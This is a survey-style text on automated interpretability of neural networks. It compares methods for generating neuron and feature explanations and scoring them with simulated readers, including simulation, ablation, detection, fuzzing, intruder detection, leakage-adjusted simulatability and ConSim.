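McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found that human experts often gave different features the same label. They used only 235 different labels for 722 features of two language models, and labeled 101 of the features "plural nouns". Identifying one feature among 722 takes 9.5 bits of information. The labels provide 6.65 bits on average, which leaves a reader with the equivalent of about seven candidates.

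This average is the mutual information between labels and features, which is MILAN's unweighted score averaged over all the features. "Plural nouns" contributes 2.8 bits, and a label used once contributes the full 9.5. Some of the repetition may be harmless, since the 101 features are spread over 18 layers and several could do much the same thing. But the experts' notes distinguish some of them, for example as active in algebra or in scientific writing. A mutual-information criterion would favour labels with such details, provided the speaker could produce them.

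### Prompted describers and MAIA

Applying MILAN to a new kind of data requires new annotations, as *CoSy* (2024) points out. *DeViL* (2023) trained another captioner on MILAN's annotations and raised the average BERTScore from 0.362 to 0.382. By then OpenAI was already prompting GPT-4 to describe neurons from examples, without annotations. A prompted model learns how people describe things from the general text it was trained on, and researchers seldom collect human descriptions of the same examples to compare with the model's.

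The prompt also affects what the speaker says. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) gives its describer up to five examples and asks for one short sentence with "no hedging". A prompt in *ADAG* (2026) asks for "as few words as possible". Experts hedge when they have room. In McCann's data, 70 features came with a note from the annotator, and 39 of those notes contained qualifications such as "mostly" or "sometimes". A describer told not to hedge will drop these qualifications, and readers will think its description is more exact than it is.

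A model that only looks at fixed examples cannot test its guesses about what a neuron responds to. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, a system that tests its guesses by running experiments. It uses GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, to write small programs that retrieve the images that activate a neuron most, generate or edit others, and measure the neuron's response. If the top images show pets in bow ties, MAIA can generate a child in a bow tie, or swap the bow tie for a plain shirt, and check whether the activation changes.

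The researchers compared MAIA with MILAN on 100 neurons from each of three networks, and human experts used MAIA's tools to describe a quarter of these neurons. GPT-4 turned each description into prompts for images that should or should not activate the neuron, and an image generator produced the images. MAIA's descriptions predicted the activations better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as the experts'. However, the model that wrote MAIA's descriptions is closely related to the GPT-4 model that turned all the descriptions into prompts, which may have favoured MAIA's phrasing.

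A further comparison used 85 synthetic neurons, each an object detector set to respond to a known concept. Human judges saw the correct answer and chose which of two descriptions was closer to it. They preferred MAIA to MILAN in 73% of trials, the experts to MILAN in 83%, and MAIA to the experts in 53%. The experts had again described only a quarter of the neurons, so the first two figures cover different sets of neurons. The concepts came from MILAN's human annotations, limited to simple ones that the detector could find. Every synthetic neuron therefore responds to a concept with a short English name, and the result does not extend to neurons that lack one.

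Rott Shaham and colleagues say that MAIA still needs human supervision because it is prone to confirmation bias and draws conclusions from small samples. Oikarinen and colleagues later ran it with a newer model and paid raters to mark which images contained the concept in each description. The ratings for MAIA's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.12 with the neurons' activations. CLIP-Dissect, a simpler method from 2023, reached 0.16, and the best method, which chooses from a predefined set of concepts, reached 0.19. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that MAIA's descriptions are too specific to the strongest activations and too uneven in quality. An agent that starts from the top examples, as MAIA often does, can still be biased toward them even though it can run experiments. MAIA remains in use, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of it to label visual concepts.

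### Explainers that learn from other models' labels

Since 2025, several groups have trained explainers that describe a feature from its direction, the list of numbers it contributes to an activation, without seeing any example texts. Training still requires descriptions, and most groups take them from Neuronpedia, a public website of explanations that language models wrote from the texts that activate each feature most strongly.

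Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe its own features. A judge model scored its descriptions of unseen features at 76 out of 100 for similarity to Neuronpedia's, compared with 70 for a different model of similar size. When a simulator used the descriptions to predict activations, Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions scored slightly higher than the labels it had learned from, 45 against 43, which Li and colleagues attribute to errors in the labels.

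Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the explainer in *SAEVerbalizer* on up to 48,000 Neuronpedia explanations, and warn that it may inherit their errors. Its descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% of the features in the broadest test set, up from 2% before training. A language model had first filtered the training and test features, keeping only those whose examples shared a coherent pattern and whose explanation was specific. The filtering makes the labels cleaner but removes the features that are hardest to put into words, so the 52% does not apply to them.

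He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, used Neuronpedia's labels only as a starting point. Their explainer then wrote several descriptions of each feature, a second model wrote texts to fit each description, and the researchers ran those texts through the target model. Further training favoured the descriptions whose texts activated the feature most. Neuronpedia had labelled one feature as coding syntax for web development or programming, but a text written to fit that label did not activate it at all. The trained explainer described the feature as references to the programming language Dart, and a matching text activated it strongly. Because this feedback comes from the target model, it is evidence about what the feature encodes. But each description is scored only by the text that activates the feature most, which may reward descriptions that list many things. The Dart description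 also names a library, a file, a class and two programming concepts.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses no labels. It adds a feature to a vision model's internal state while the model processes a blank white image, and the attached language model then describes what it detects.

None of these explainers learns from descriptions that people wrote for the purpose, and natural language autoencoders also start from summaries written by a model. People are involved mainly in evaluation. Li and colleagues, for instance, found 81.25% agreement between their judge model and humans on whether two descriptions mean the same thing. That figure does not measure how likely a person shown the same examples would be to write either description, which is the probability MILAN's captioner learned from its 60,000 annotations.

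## Scoring explanations of neurons with a simulated reader

An explanation of a neuron implies predictions. If a neuron responds to days of the week, it should be active on "Wednesday" and inactive on "pizza". In 2023 OpenAI used this idea to build an automatic test of explanations. One model writes an explanation, another uses it to predict the neuron's activations, and the score measures how well the predictions match the real values. Researchers have since changed almost every part of the procedure, but most of them still grade an explanation by what a model can predict from it.

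### From an explanation to a score

OpenAI's target model was GPT-2 XL. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, the researchers ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through the model and recorded each neuron's activation on every token. GPT-4, the explainer, received the five excerpts with a neuron's highest activations and wrote a short explanation of the neuron.

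GPT-4 was also the *simulator*. It received the explanation and some new excerpts without their activations, and predicted an activation for each token. The usual test has ten excerpts, five in which the neuron is highly active and five chosen at random. The highly active excerpts are needed because most neurons are active so rarely that a few random excerpts may contain no activity to predict.

The score is the Pearson correlation between true and simulated activations:

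r = Σ (a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √[Σ (a_t − ā)² × Σ (s_t − s̄)²]

Here a_t is the true activation on token t, s_t is the simulated activation, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all test tokens. Doubling every prediction leaves r unchanged, so the simulator only has to get the relative sizes right.

Suppose a neuron responds to big cats, but its explanation reads "mentions of tigers". A simulator and a person both read the explanation and predict the activations for a six-token text:

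| | Our | striped | tiger | and | lion | slept | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 0 | |
| Simulator | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Person | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

For the simulator, the numerator is 56 and the two sums under the square root are 96.8 and 62, which gives 0.72. For the person, the numerator is 46.5 and the sums are 96.8 and 67.5, which gives 0.58.

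The explanation doesn't mention lions, so the person, who took it literally, gave "lion" a zero. The simulator gave it a 2, perhaps because tigers and lions often occur together in the text it learned from. That 2 accounts for the entire difference between the simulator's score of 0.72 and the person's 0.58, since the simulator would have scored 0.55 with a zero on "lion". A researcher who wants to know what people learn from the explanation needs the person's score, but simulation scoring gives only the simulator's.

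### Replacing the neuron with the prediction

Correlation counts every token equally, whether or not the neuron affects the output there. OpenAI's *ablation score* measures the effect on the output instead. While the target model runs, researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and compare the model's next-token predictions with its normal predictions. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the formula, which in shortened form is:

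ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the altered predictions and the normal ones, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. For D(mean), the researchers hold the neuron at its average value. If this shifts the predictions by 0.020 and using the simulated values shifts them by 0.015, the score is 0.25. A perfect simulation scores 1, and an explanation scores below zero if its simulated values shift the predictions more than the average value does.

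The predictions must now match the activations in scale as well as pattern. Even with the best rescaling, predictions with a correlation of r account for only r² of the variance in the activations, which is 52% for the simulator in the example and 33% for the person. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found a quadratic relationship between the two scores in an image classifier. Its best method averaged 0.38 on correlation but only 0.07 on ablation. Ablation scoring also takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly reported correlations, which it had found to be a reasonable guide to ablation scores.

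Most of the explanations scored badly on either measure. OpenAI found more than 1,000 neurons out of 307,200 with a correlation of at least 0.8, but said most of those were not very interesting. Scores were lower in deeper layers and fell sharply for larger target models. A low score can mean that the neuron has no short description, that the explainer failed to find it, or that the simulator made poor predictions from it. Many of the low scores were probably due to the neurons themselves. Atkinson and Feucht describe a search for combinations of neurons that would be easier to explain, which raised the average score in one layer from 0.15 to 0.72. But the search adjusted each combination to fit the simulator's predictions, so some of the gain may reflect how GPT-4 interprets explanations.

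### How the simulator compares with people

OpenAI also hired contractors to write and evaluate explanations, and the contractors' explanations were better than GPT-4's. According to Atkinson and Feucht, people also preferred explanations with higher scores. This mattered because the explainer and simulator might otherwise have used a shared code that predicted activations but meant nothing to people. Larger simulators did better, but even the best had not reached human performance.

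A preference shows only that people and the simulator rank explanations in a similar order, not that they draw the same conclusions from a given explanation. The person who gave "lion" a zero could easily agree with the simulator that "mentions of tigers" is a better explanation than "nouns".

Lee and colleagues compared simulation scores with human ratings of explanations from five prompts. Five of the researchers rated the explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. When GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, replacing OpenAI's prompt with the best new one raised the average simulation score from 0.17 to 0.21 and the average rating from 3.49 to 4.31. The same prompt ranked first on both measures, and OpenAI's ranked last. When GPT-4 wrote the explanations, the prompts did not differ significantly overall on either measure. So simulation scores can reflect an improvement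 that people also notice, at least on average over many neurons. The study doesn't show how often simulation scores and human ratings would agree for a single neuron.

Human raters can also miss the same flaws in an explanation that the simulator misses. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), an earlier version of Oikarinen and colleagues' study of crowd-sourced ratings, notes that most human studies ask only whether an explanation matches the inputs that activate a neuron most. Raters in such a study cannot tell when an explanation also covers many inputs that leave the neuron inactive.

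### Why broad explanations score well

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. To see how simulation treats the two errors, suppose that each of the five top excerpts contains one active "stop", which follows "don't" in three excerpts and "won't" in two. With 64 tokens per excerpt, the test covers 640 tokens. Also suppose that every active token has an activation of 1 and that the simulator follows each explanation exactly.

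| Explanation | No "stop" in the random excerpts | One other "stop" in the random excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The narrow explanation loses points for the two cases it misses because the test includes excerpts chosen for having the feature active. The broad explanation is wrong about some text where the feature is inactive, but the test samples inactive text at random and so rarely includes the passages it gets wrong. The broad explanation would score higher here even if the feature were inactive for nine out of ten uses of "stop" in English.

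Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, calculate how rarely the test detects such errors. Their hypothetical neuron is active only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001", so half of what the explanation predicts is false. The explanation loses points only if "2001" appears in at least one of the five random excerpts. If a share p of all excerpts contain "2001", the probability of this is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p for small p. If p is 0.001, the explanation gets a perfect score 99.5% of the time.

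OpenAI's researchers noticed that their explanations were too broad, so they had GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the explanation. This raised the scores. EleutherAI suggests taking counterexamples from texts that activate similar features, because these are likely to contain the word "stop" in the wrong context. Both approaches make the test harder where a broad explanation fails, but random excerpts are easier to collect and remain the usual choice.

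### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, which is slow and expensive. In July 2024 EleutherAI proposed two tests that need only yes-or-no answers. In *detection*, a model reads an explanation and a few passages, then decides whether each passage activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. To create examples where the correct answer is no, the researchers mark random tokens on which the feature is inactive.

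The score is usually balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on positive and negative examples. EleutherAI's detection test used 50 activating passages and 20 non-activating ones for each feature. A simulated reader that accepts 45 of the 50 and rejects 12 of the 20 would score (0.9 + 0.6) / 2, or 0.75, while random guessing would average 0.5. The 50 passages come equally from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so an explanation that fits only the strongest activations gets a lower score.

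Detection or fuzzing cost about 38 times less than simulation when the same model was the reader. EleutherAI estimated the cost of explaining and scoring 1.5 million features at $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score. This is moderate agreement between two model-based scores, and it doesn't show which is closer to a human reader. The group also found that its scorer "utterly fails" to recognize wrongly marked passages, and suspected that the task was too hard for it. Because both tests draw their negative examples at random, they still tend to favour broad explanations.

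### Simulators trained for the task

Researchers can also train a simulator that needs less compute, instead of simplifying the task. In 2024 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to write explanations of neurons and to simulate them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that Transluce generated several candidate explanations for each neuron and trained on the top-scoring ones.

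Training a simulator may improve its predictions of activations without making it read explanations as a person would. If it learns from real activations, it can pick up general facts about neurons, such as that those active on "tiger" are often active on "lion" too, and apply them whatever the explanation says. It can also learn regularities in the test material. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) trained a small scorer on text snippets from Neuronpedia without any explanations. It reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with them. Most of the snippets had been cut so that the highest activation fell on the middle token, a pattern a scorer can learn without the explanation. The scorer trained with explanations did rely on them, though, and lost more than half its score when Chen replaced them with blanks.

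Oikarinen and Weng say that the simulator should be a different model from the explainer, because two copies of the same model can share a misunderstanding and still get a high score. They say it should also be *human aligned*, meaning that it predicts roughly what a person would from the same explanation.

Oikarinen and Weng's own simulator, for image networks, is a model that scores how well a text matches a picture. Its predicted activation is the estimated probability that a concept is present in the picture. It can therefore predict that a tiger neuron will respond to a picture of a lion only if it assigns that picture a high probability of showing a tiger. To bring the probabilities closer to human judgments, Oikarinen and Weng fitted two parameters to the category labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. But the fit covers only whether a photograph belongs to a named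 category, and nobody compared the simulator's predictions with those of people who had read the explanations.

The explainer and simulator may be too similar even when they are separate models. Oikarinen and Weng tested their explanation method with category labels and with a model related to the simulator. The version with the related model scored higher (0.38 against 0.29 on one network). They suspect this is partly because the two models represent concepts similarly, whereas the labels include words such as "leporid" (the rabbit and hare family) that the simulator may handle poorly. The advantage remained with a simulator from another model family, so similarity is unlikely to explain all of it.

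Explanations like MILAN's, which cover only a neuron's strongest activations, also leave out most of what the neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng found that, of 50,000 images, the 100 that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its effect on the network's performance.

### What the top-scoring explanations get wrong

Huang and colleagues examined 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's release. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases covered by each explanation and put them in sentences. The researchers also searched for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered it. They then checked the material by hand. GPT-3.5 was therefore another simulated reader, but it had the easier task of judging whether a phrase fits a description.

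The neurons were active on 64% of the phrases their explanations covered, and the explanations covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neurons. One neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". An explanation's accuracy on this test had almost no correlation with its original score (−0.1).

That correlation looks worse than it is, because all 300 explanations came from the top 0.6% and had similar scores. The 50% is also a little harsh, since the test counts even the weakest activation, whereas OpenAI had said only that a score of 0.8 meant an explanation covered most of a neuron's strongest activity. The 64% is harder to excuse, because any activation above zero counted in the explanation's favour and more than a third of the phrases still produced none. A broad explanation would produce this error, and simulation rarely catches it.

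Huang and colleagues also asked whether the neurons have the role in the model's computation that their explanations suggest. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", which it completes correctly. Then they replaced a neuron's activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the output should change to 2001. This *interchange intervention* tests what the rest of the network uses the activations for, which the ablation score does not. An explanation can predict activations well enough to replace them and still misdescribe that use.

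They found no single neuron whose replacement changed the output in this way, so they tried groups. Choosing the neurons with the best-scoring explanations for a concept worked about as well as choosing at random, except for numbers, where it did somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the concept worked far better. If single neurons never carry a concept alone, no explanation of one could have passed the original test, and neurons may be the wrong unit to study. The group results are stronger evidence against the explanations, because neurons with the right effect were available and choosing by explanation score missed them. OpenAI had acknowledged in its own summary that the explanations cover a neuron's inputs but not its effects. A neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and an explanation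 of its inputs would be the same in both cases.

Finally, Huang and colleagues object that explanations written in English are ambiguous. One explanation is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it isn't clear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "pizza and related food items", which may or may not include pasta. A simulator can't ask what a phrase was meant to cover, as a human listener could, so the score depends on how it interprets the phrase, even when many people would interpret it differently.

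Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language, so that their meaning would not depend on the reader. People would need training to read them, however. Oikarinen and Weng use a partly formal notation, a weighted list of concepts, and one of their lists begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski". The weights specify how much each concept contributes, but someone still has to decide what counts as a snowmobile.

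### Features of networks that have learned nothing

If a high score showed that researchers had found something the target model learned, explanations of a model with random weights should score badly. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the trained models and of versions with randomized weights. Then they had Llama-3.1-70B explain 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the explanations by fuzzing.

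In the largest model, the scores for the random versions were close to those for the trained one. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual representation, so that its activations had no stable connection with the text. The scores were then near chance. Fuzzing can therefore detect when there is nothing to explain, but it does not distinguish learned features from whatever a random network passes on from its input.

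Much of what the random networks pass on seems to be the identity of single words, since their features were mostly active on one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in deeper layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things. A feature that responds only to "stop" is easy to explain, and the explanation is true. The scores therefore rated the explanations correctly, but they cannot support the claim that an autoencoder has uncovered the model's reasoning. The comparison also depends on model size. The random versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference in one-layer models.

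### Leaving out the explanation

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, think that scoring a feature through its explanation doesn't show whether a poor score is due to the feature or to the model that explained it. They propose *intruder detection*, in which the reader sees five short passages with marked tokens and has to find the only one that does not activate the feature. The reader never sees an explanation, so features that people can recognize but not easily name can still score well.

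Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 features and were right 64% of the time on average, or 78% when the passages came from the strongest activations. Across features, the correlation between their accuracy and that of the model Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 0.83. The correlation between two human readers was 0.87, although on only 40 features with three to five questions each. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, had a correlation of 0.52 with the human readers. So people and the stronger models find the same features easy or hard, but they may not choose the same answer on a given question.

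The human results also give a standard for judging the older scores. Across the 105 features, the correlation with human accuracy was 0.77 for fuzzing and 0.48 for detection. The people did a different task from the models in this comparison, so some of the gap is expected.

Intruder detection has a clear advantage as a measure of features because it doesn't depend on an explainer or its prompt. But it doesn't show whether a particular explanation of a feature is true, so anyone who relies on written explanations still needs a real or simulated reader to test them.

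### Practice in 2026

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) identifies OpenAI's simulation and EleutherAI's Delphi software for detection and fuzzing as the two dominant systems. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes simulation as part of a typical pipeline. Some groups skip the prediction step. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads the passages that activate a feature most, describes the feature and grades it against a rubric. The researchers validated these grades against human annotators' grades, but a grade based only on the strongest activations cannot show whether a description is too broad.

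Researchers often use these scores to compare autoencoder designs. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that arbitrary scoring choices affect the scores more than the designs do. They rescored the same features with different text collections, random samples, explainers and wordings, and measured what share of the variation came from stable differences between features. A share of 1 would mean a feature always gets the same score, and values near zero mean its score is mostly noise. The table gives results for two target models, Pythia-160M and then Apertus-8B.

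| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Random sample of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly change when the explanation is reworded, as they should if the simulated reader understands it. Using a new sample of examples changes the ranking of features almost completely, though the average score over all features stays about the same. Detection is the most consistent method overall, and fuzzing is unreliable throughout. However, fuzzing was much closer than detection to human accuracy in Paulo and Belrose's study. They tested each feature on 100 prompts, which averages out some of the noise, so fuzzing may need many more questions per feature than it usually gets. The safest comparisons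 are between average scores over many features, with everything but the autoencoder held constant.

Chen checked whether a scorer needs the explanation. In fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, wrongly marked passages had an average of 3.6 marks and correctly marked ones had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the wrong passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.84 for language models that had read the explanations. Simulation data had a similar weakness. On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.16 with the true activations. Predicting 1 for every token in the five top excerpts and 0 elsewhere gave 0.23, because much of the correlation comes from knowing which excerpts are active rather than which words are.

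This doesn't mean that the language models used these clues. GPT-4 was never shown which excerpts were the top ones, and when Chen evened out the marks in the fuzzing data, the accuracy of the one original scorer available for retesting barely changed. Chen also did not find that the clues had changed which features or autoencoders scored higher. But counting marks gets a fuzzing accuracy of 0.97, which makes a score of 0.84 less impressive, so Chen recommends reporting the best rule of this kind next to every score.

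Chen also tested scorers with explanations shuffled between features, on text cut at random points so that position would not be a clue. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, made predictions that correlated with the true activations at 0.33 when it read the right explanation and 0.01 when it read another feature's. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.19 and 0.02. Both models were clearly using the explanations, but the test doesn't show that a person would have made the same predictions. A simulator that reads "mentions of tigers" and expects some activity on "lion" would also pass, because its predictions depend on the explanation.

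## Predicting a model's behaviour with a simulated reader

A simulator that reads the explanation "mentions of tigers" has to predict numbers inside a network, but most people who want an AI system explained want to know what it will do. *Simulatability* is the extent to which a reader of explanations can predict a model's behaviour. The reader sees an input and guesses the target model's output, which researchers can easily check by running the model on the same input.

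Correct predictions are harder to interpret than wrong ones, because readers can make them without using the explanation. Anyone who can tell a favourable film review from a hostile one will predict most of the answers of a program that classifies reviews this way. To measure what an explanation adds, a study has to compare predictions made with it and without it.

### Human readers

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether five explanation methods helped people predict a model's behaviour on text and tabular data. In *forward simulation*, participants predict the output for a new input. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict what the model will do when the input changes. The explanations clearly helped in very few cases. LIME, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output, helped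 with tabular data, and a method based on prototypes helped in the counterfactual test. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them.

None of the five methods clearly helped with forward simulation on text. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) notes that participants in that test saw explanations only while they were learning about the model, so they had to remember them later. Its study alternates learning and testing to reduce this problem. Forgetting may therefore explain part of the poor result, and a reader that keeps the whole text in view would not have this problem.

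*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes trained algorithmic agents that take the place of human participants, and checks them partly against Hase and Bansal's results with people. An agent passes if it does relatively well with explanations that help people and relatively badly with those that don't, even if its accuracy differs from theirs.

### Explanations that give the answer away

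*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used the small language model T5-Base as the reader. The target models answered common-sense questions or judged how two sentences relate, and wrote an explanation for each answer. The reader had to predict each answer after seeing the explanation for it, which could make the task trivial. For example, one question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to, and the explanation says "you are likely to be exhausted". A reader can pick "exhaustion" from this without learning how the model reached its answer.

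The researchers trained T5 to predict the target model's answers, sometimes withholding the input or the explanation. It could then make three predictions for each example: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation *leaks* if T5 can predict the answer from the explanation alone. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) measures the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and averages the two:

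LAS₁ = average of (correct from both − correct from input alone), over leaking explanations

LAS₀ = the same average, over non-leaking explanations

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Here "correct" is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives invented results for 100 examples.

| Explanations | Number | Correct from input alone | Correct from both | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
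| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 78 | +22.5 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 9 | −15 |
| All | 100 | 72 | 87 | +15 |

Explanations appear to help by 15 points, but the LAS is only 3.75, because the ones that don't state the answer mislead the reader.

The adjustment made a large difference. One type of target model wrote its explanations without seeing its answers. T5 predicted 93.7% of those answers on the sentence task, but the LAS was −15.8. Explanations written by people had an LAS of 4.3 on the same task and 14.7 on the common-sense questions. Hase and colleagues do not consider leaking a fault, since good explanations often contain the answer. But T5 classed about 97% of the human explanations for the sentence task as leaking, so half of the 4.3 score depends on the remaining 3%.

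To check T5 against people, three of the researchers did its task on 600 examples. In 78% of cases, they agreed with T5 about whether an explanation leaked. They agreed less about whether an explanation helped. Adding the explanation changed T5's prediction from wrong to right in 159 cases, but had the same effect on the researchers in only 50 of these. In most of the others it made no difference to them, often because they could already predict the answer from the input. Across all 600 examples, the correlation between the researchers' gains and T5's was 0.29.

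Hase and colleagues also found that people were better than T5 at predicting human answers but worse at predicting models' answers. T5 had trained on the target model's answers, while the researchers it was compared with started without any practice, so the result does not necessarily mean that models are better than people at using each other's explanations.

Online workers then rated the explanations, and their ratings did not follow the LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether T5 could guess the answer from the explanation alone. Training explanations to get high ratings could therefore make more of them leak the answer without making the model easier to predict.

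### Predicting answers to related questions

Another way to prevent leaks is to test the reader on a different question from the one the model explained. If a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measured how often such expectations are correct.

Their procedure has four steps:

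1. The target model answers a question x and gives an explanation e.
2. Another language model writes several related questions, called counterfactuals.
3. A reader infers the target model's answer to each one from x, e and the original answer, or reports that the explanation implies no answer.
4. The target model answers the same questions.

If C* is the set of questions for which the reader inferred an answer, *precision* is the share of inferences that match the target model's answers:

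precision = (1 / |C*|) × Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)], summed over x′ in C*

Here h(x′) is the inferred answer, o(x′) is the actual one, and the bracket counts 1 when they match. If a reader can infer answers to six out of ten questions and five are right, precision is 5/6, or 0.83. *Generality* measures how varied these questions are:

generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″), over all pairs of different questions in C*

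The similarity α between two questions can be measured by how many words they share. If common words such as "can" are ignored, "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one of three distinct words, so α is 1/3. If C* contained only these two questions, generality would be 0.67.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, precision was about 80%. In one case, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because most Moroccans are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. It then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01, compared with 0.39 between different people's plausibility ratings).

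The 80% is hard to judge because the experiment did not test readers who saw no explanation. Guessing would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, and readers who saw only the original question and answer might do better. When Chen and colleagues forced a model to explain the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This shows that the measure can detect very bad explanations, but not how much ordinary ones help.

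People disagreed about what an explanation implied, even after passing a qualification test. If a model compares the lifespans of monkeys and humans, some readers think they can infer from this how it will compare turtles with sharks, and others don't. Chen and colleagues therefore told readers to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and use ordinary human knowledge to fill gaps. They then measured how well people's inferences agreed with those of language models, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The second task in the table is predicting which of two replies to an online post a model will prefer.

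| Task | Two people | Person and GPT-3.5 | Person and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| Choosing a reply | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. This is a low standard on the second task, because people hardly agreed at all. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of people for that task and kept human readers for StrategyQA, where people agreed more.

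This also affects their comparison of the tasks. Precision was higher for choosing a reply (89.0%) than for StrategyQA (79.8%), although the target models were less accurate at choosing replies. They conclude that explanations are not always more precise on easier tasks. But the reader was GPT-4 for choosing a reply and a person for StrategyQA, and GPT-4 may be better than people at predicting language models. The comparison between target models is more reliable, since GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's with either kind of reader.

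### ConSim

Human studies are too expensive for comparing many explanation methods on many models. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduces an automatic test for this purpose. The target models are text classifiers, such as one that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. The explanations are lists of concepts. To find the concepts, a sparse autoencoder or a similar method splits the classifier's activations into components, and the words that activate a component most serve as its description. A second calculation estimates how much each concept contributes to each class.

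A language model then takes the part of the user, in three phases:

1. It reads a description of the task, with or without the concepts that matter most for each class.
2. It sees example texts with the classifier's predictions, with or without the concepts behind each prediction.
3. It sees new texts, with no explanations, and predicts the classifier's output.

The score is the share of correct predictions in the third phase. This phase omits explanations because they could reveal the output. Each prompt contains 20 examples to learn from and 20 to predict, and the researchers chose them so that the classifier was wrong about half the time. A reader who simply classified every text correctly would therefore score about 0.5.

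Testing 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation method and other choices cost about $7 with GPT-4o-mini as the reader. Scores are comparable only when everything except the explanation method stays the same, so Poché and colleagues ranked the methods separately for each combination of the other choices, then checked which method in each pair ranked higher more often. Non-negative matrix factorization, which describes activations as sums of positive parts, came first overall. Sparse autoencoders also did well, while two older methods, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, did worse than no explanation.

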